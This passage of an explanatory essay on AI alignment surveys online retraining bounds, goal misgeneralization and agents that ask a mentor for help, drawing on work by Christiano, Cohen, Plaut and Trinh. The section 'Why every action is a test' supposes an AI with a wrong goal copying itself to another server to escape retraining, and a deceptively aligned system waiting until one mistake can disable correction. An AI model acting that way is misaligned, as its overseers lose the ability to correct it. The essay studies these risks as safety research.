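For example, suppose an assistant makes a million purchases for a company and can waste at most $10 on each. If retraining lags 1,000 purchases behind, ρk√T is $10 million, which is the most the assistant could waste anyway, so the bound is uninformative. If the lag is 10 purchases, ρk√T is $100,000, or ten cents per purchase. Both figures leave out the constant factor in the O. The bound is informative only if the delay k is well below √T, so a system that makes consequential decisions quickly also needs quick retraining.

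Christiano argues that online training can meet this aim if the designers have a perfect measure of how good each decision is. The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from individual decisions, which training works directly to reduce. If the shortfall were a convex function of the network's weights, meaning roughly that it had a single valley, standard results would give the bound. For neural networks it isn't convex, and he concedes that a proof is out of reach. He expects something similar to hold anyway, partly because the failings of the training method also limit what a system with the wrong goal can do. He adds that any satisfactory approach to alignment must already make the intended goal about as easy to find as a wrong one.

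Christiano introduces the low-stakes condition to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of rare disasters. He doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. He also warns that low-stakes situations can still go very badly. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, thousands of small decisions may gradually make things worse, even though none of them matters much by itself. In that case the training objective is at fault, and faster retraining would not help.

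It is easier to keep stakes low if the world changes gradually, because training on small changes can correct a goal before large ones arrive. In an encouraging CoinRun result, Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin at random places in the last 20% of each level, and it coped with coins anywhere in the level. Moving the cheese a short distance worked less well in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments. Some changes are also abrupt, as when Alice's assistant went from a year of restaurant meetings to a pandemic within weeks.

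### Why every action is a test

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argue that continual learning doesn't eliminate goal misgeneralization. We can treat each of a system's actions as a test and everything before it as training. Retraining the system every night only adds a day to the training before the next test. If the system has the wrong goal in the morning, one of its actions that day could prevent further corrections. For example, it could start a copy of itself on another server, where no learning algorithm will change the copy.

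The bound of 20 mistakes holds for every sequence of mazes, so it still holds if the mouse's own choices determine which maze comes next. It fails if the mouse can alter the feedback or prevent the update. For example, the copy on the other server can repeat one mistake indefinitely.

Online training corrected Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent, but only because the trees grew back. Hubinger and Shah's argument is therefore strongest where Christiano's condition fails. It matters little that each action is a test when every mistake is small and reversible, but if one mistake can disable the retraining, even a bound of a single mistake is not enough protection. A deceptively aligned system would make this worse, because it would wait until one mistake could disable the retraining.

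Some theoretical guarantees obscure irreversible mistakes because they evaluate each decision from the agent's current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Once the agent is in Hell, the low-reward state, all its actions are equally bad, so such a guarantee counts every later decision as optimal.

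Trial and error can't solve this problem, because the only informative trial can't be undone. According to Plaut and colleagues, researchers get around this by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, that it already knows enough to avoid the fatal ones, or that it can ask someone.

### Asking before acting

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated agents to detect and avoid states they couldn't get out of by themselves, and to ask for help if they entered one anyway. For example, a robot arm might push an object off its table and need a person to put it back. This approach reduces the need for people to watch the training, but it relies on a person being able to reverse the error. If nobody can, the agent has to ask for help before it acts.

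Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that does this. It imitates a human demonstrator and can hand over any decision to her. The agent keeps a list of models of the demonstrator, with a weight for each that depends on how well the model has predicted her choices. At each step it does the following:

1. It selects the models it takes seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely, itself included.
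2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives to the demonstrator's taking that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the demonstrator would go to the cheese and a 10% chance that she would go to the corner, while another gives 30% and 70%. The lowest values are 30% for the cheese and 10% for the corner, which add up to 40%, so the agent asks with the remaining 60% probability.

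This approach handles a goal that depends on the date. The models "she always goes to the cheese" and "she goes to the cheese until the end of 2026 and to the corner from then on" make the same predictions throughout 2026, so the agent doesn't need to ask. On 1 January 2027 their predictions disagree completely, and the agent asks with probability 1. The demonstrator goes to the cheese, which rules out the model with the switch. The agent doesn't have to make a mistake first, because it has kept both models under consideration.

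The agent would take the switching model seriously only if α were small enough. A model that starts with one part in 34 million of the weight, like the conditional goal in the earlier example, qualifies if α is 10⁻¹⁴ but not if α is one in a million. But with a very small α, the agent also takes many stranger models seriously and asks whenever any of their outputs differ.

Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and a client leaves once it is clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes. The agent started with about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients need recommendations in three eighths of the steps, so the agent asked for help with about 4% of the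 recommendations.

The proofs guarantee much less than this simulation suggests. Cohen and colleagues show that questions become rarer over time, and that events which would be very unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remain unlikely under the agent. But the first result caps only the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking, so the agent may go on asking forever if it does so less and less often. If the right model starts with a weight of one in a million, α is one in a billion, and there are two actions, the cap is around 5 × 10³⁴. Asking at every step adds only 1 per step to the sum, so the agent could do that for as long as anyone could run it. The limit on bad events is just as loose. Even if the right model starts with half of the weight and the agent runs for only 100 steps, with α at 1/20 and two actions, an event must have a probability below roughly 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ under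 the demonstrator for the theorem to limit its probability under the agent.

The theorems also require the list to contain an exact model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. Still, they establish that an agent can in principle learn safely in a world that never resets, which earlier theory on imitation had not shown.

### The price of a guarantee

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use the list of weighted world models. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, because people find out only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

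They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. If the agent errs in 5,000 steps and each error has a one in a thousand chance of causing disaster, its chance of avoiding disaster is about 0.7%.

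The positive result needs further assumptions:

- The mentor is almost always safe. The theorem only compares the agent with her, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class is simple enough for ordinary online learning, for instance because its Littlestone dimension is finite.
- The mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, the extra risk from using an answer given in situation x′ when the agent is in situation x is at most L times the distance between the two, for some constant L.

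The agent then proposes an action by a weighted vote over policies. It asks the mentor at random on some steps, and also whenever it has never seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation. As the number of steps T grows, both its added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps in which it asks go to zero.

They may go to zero very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving aside logarithms and constant factors. For a million steps, this gives:

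| Numbers that describe a situation | Factor in the added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

When the input consists of ten numbers, the agent asks in almost three quarters of the steps, and the risk term has only halved. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, though what matters in it may depend on far fewer. These are worst-case limits, and an agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

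The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. Earlier guarantees assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. In the real world, an agent probably never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge whether the current state is similar enough to those it has seen before.

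### Does an agent notice what has changed?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents ask for help at the right moments. They trained one agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever this agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The agent didn't learn from this help, so the experiment tests the decision to ask, not online training as a whole.

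In one group of tests, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for example when even its most probable action had an unusually low probability. All five measures of uncertainty helped, even when the agent asked rarely, and they did about equally well. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed since training.

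Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual inputs, either in the picture on the screen or in the activity of one of the last layers of the agent's network. Both versions did better than the five measures of uncertainty, though the one that used the picture only barely did. Neither clearly beat an agent that asked at random times. Random asking was significantly better than any of the five measures, probably because some of the questions came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

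To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. This would be impossible in a real deployment, but both programs did far better than any other method. The first took the screen as input and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal activity as input and called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay, and seemed unable to detect where the coin was.

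Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all, because training never rewarded the agent for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. This may be too strong, since the coin did have some influence on the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. But even if the network represented the coin weakly, that evidently wasn't enough to make the agent ask a question. If this is typical, agents will fail to notice changes in features that never varied during training.

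More sensitive detectors have the opposite problem. Every day has a date that the mouse has never seen, so a detector that responds to the date would make the mouse ask every day, while one that ignores it would miss a change that depended only on the date. To ask at the right times, the agent has to know which new features matter, which designers also have to work out when they decide what to randomize.

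The rule that Plaut and colleagues use depends less on the agent noticing that a situation is new. Suppose the agent's measure of similarity ignores the date, and in January 2027 a policy proposes going to the corner. The maze looks like many from 2026, but the mentor always went to the cheese in those, so the agent has no nearby example of her going to the corner and asks for help. The rule therefore catches a policy that changes its behavior when the right choice has stayed the same.

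Comparing a proposed action with the mentor's choices in similar situations doesn't catch a policy that stays the same when the right choice has changed. Suppose the measure of similarity ignores the pandemic, and Alice's assistant proposes a restaurant, as it always has. The assistant has plenty of nearby examples in which the mentor chose a restaurant, so it goes ahead. Only the questions it asks at random can then reveal the error. If it asks about one decision in ten, nine meetings go wrong on average before the first question. Designers can accept that if the result is a few awkward evenings, but not if one of the meetings makes Alice seriously ill.
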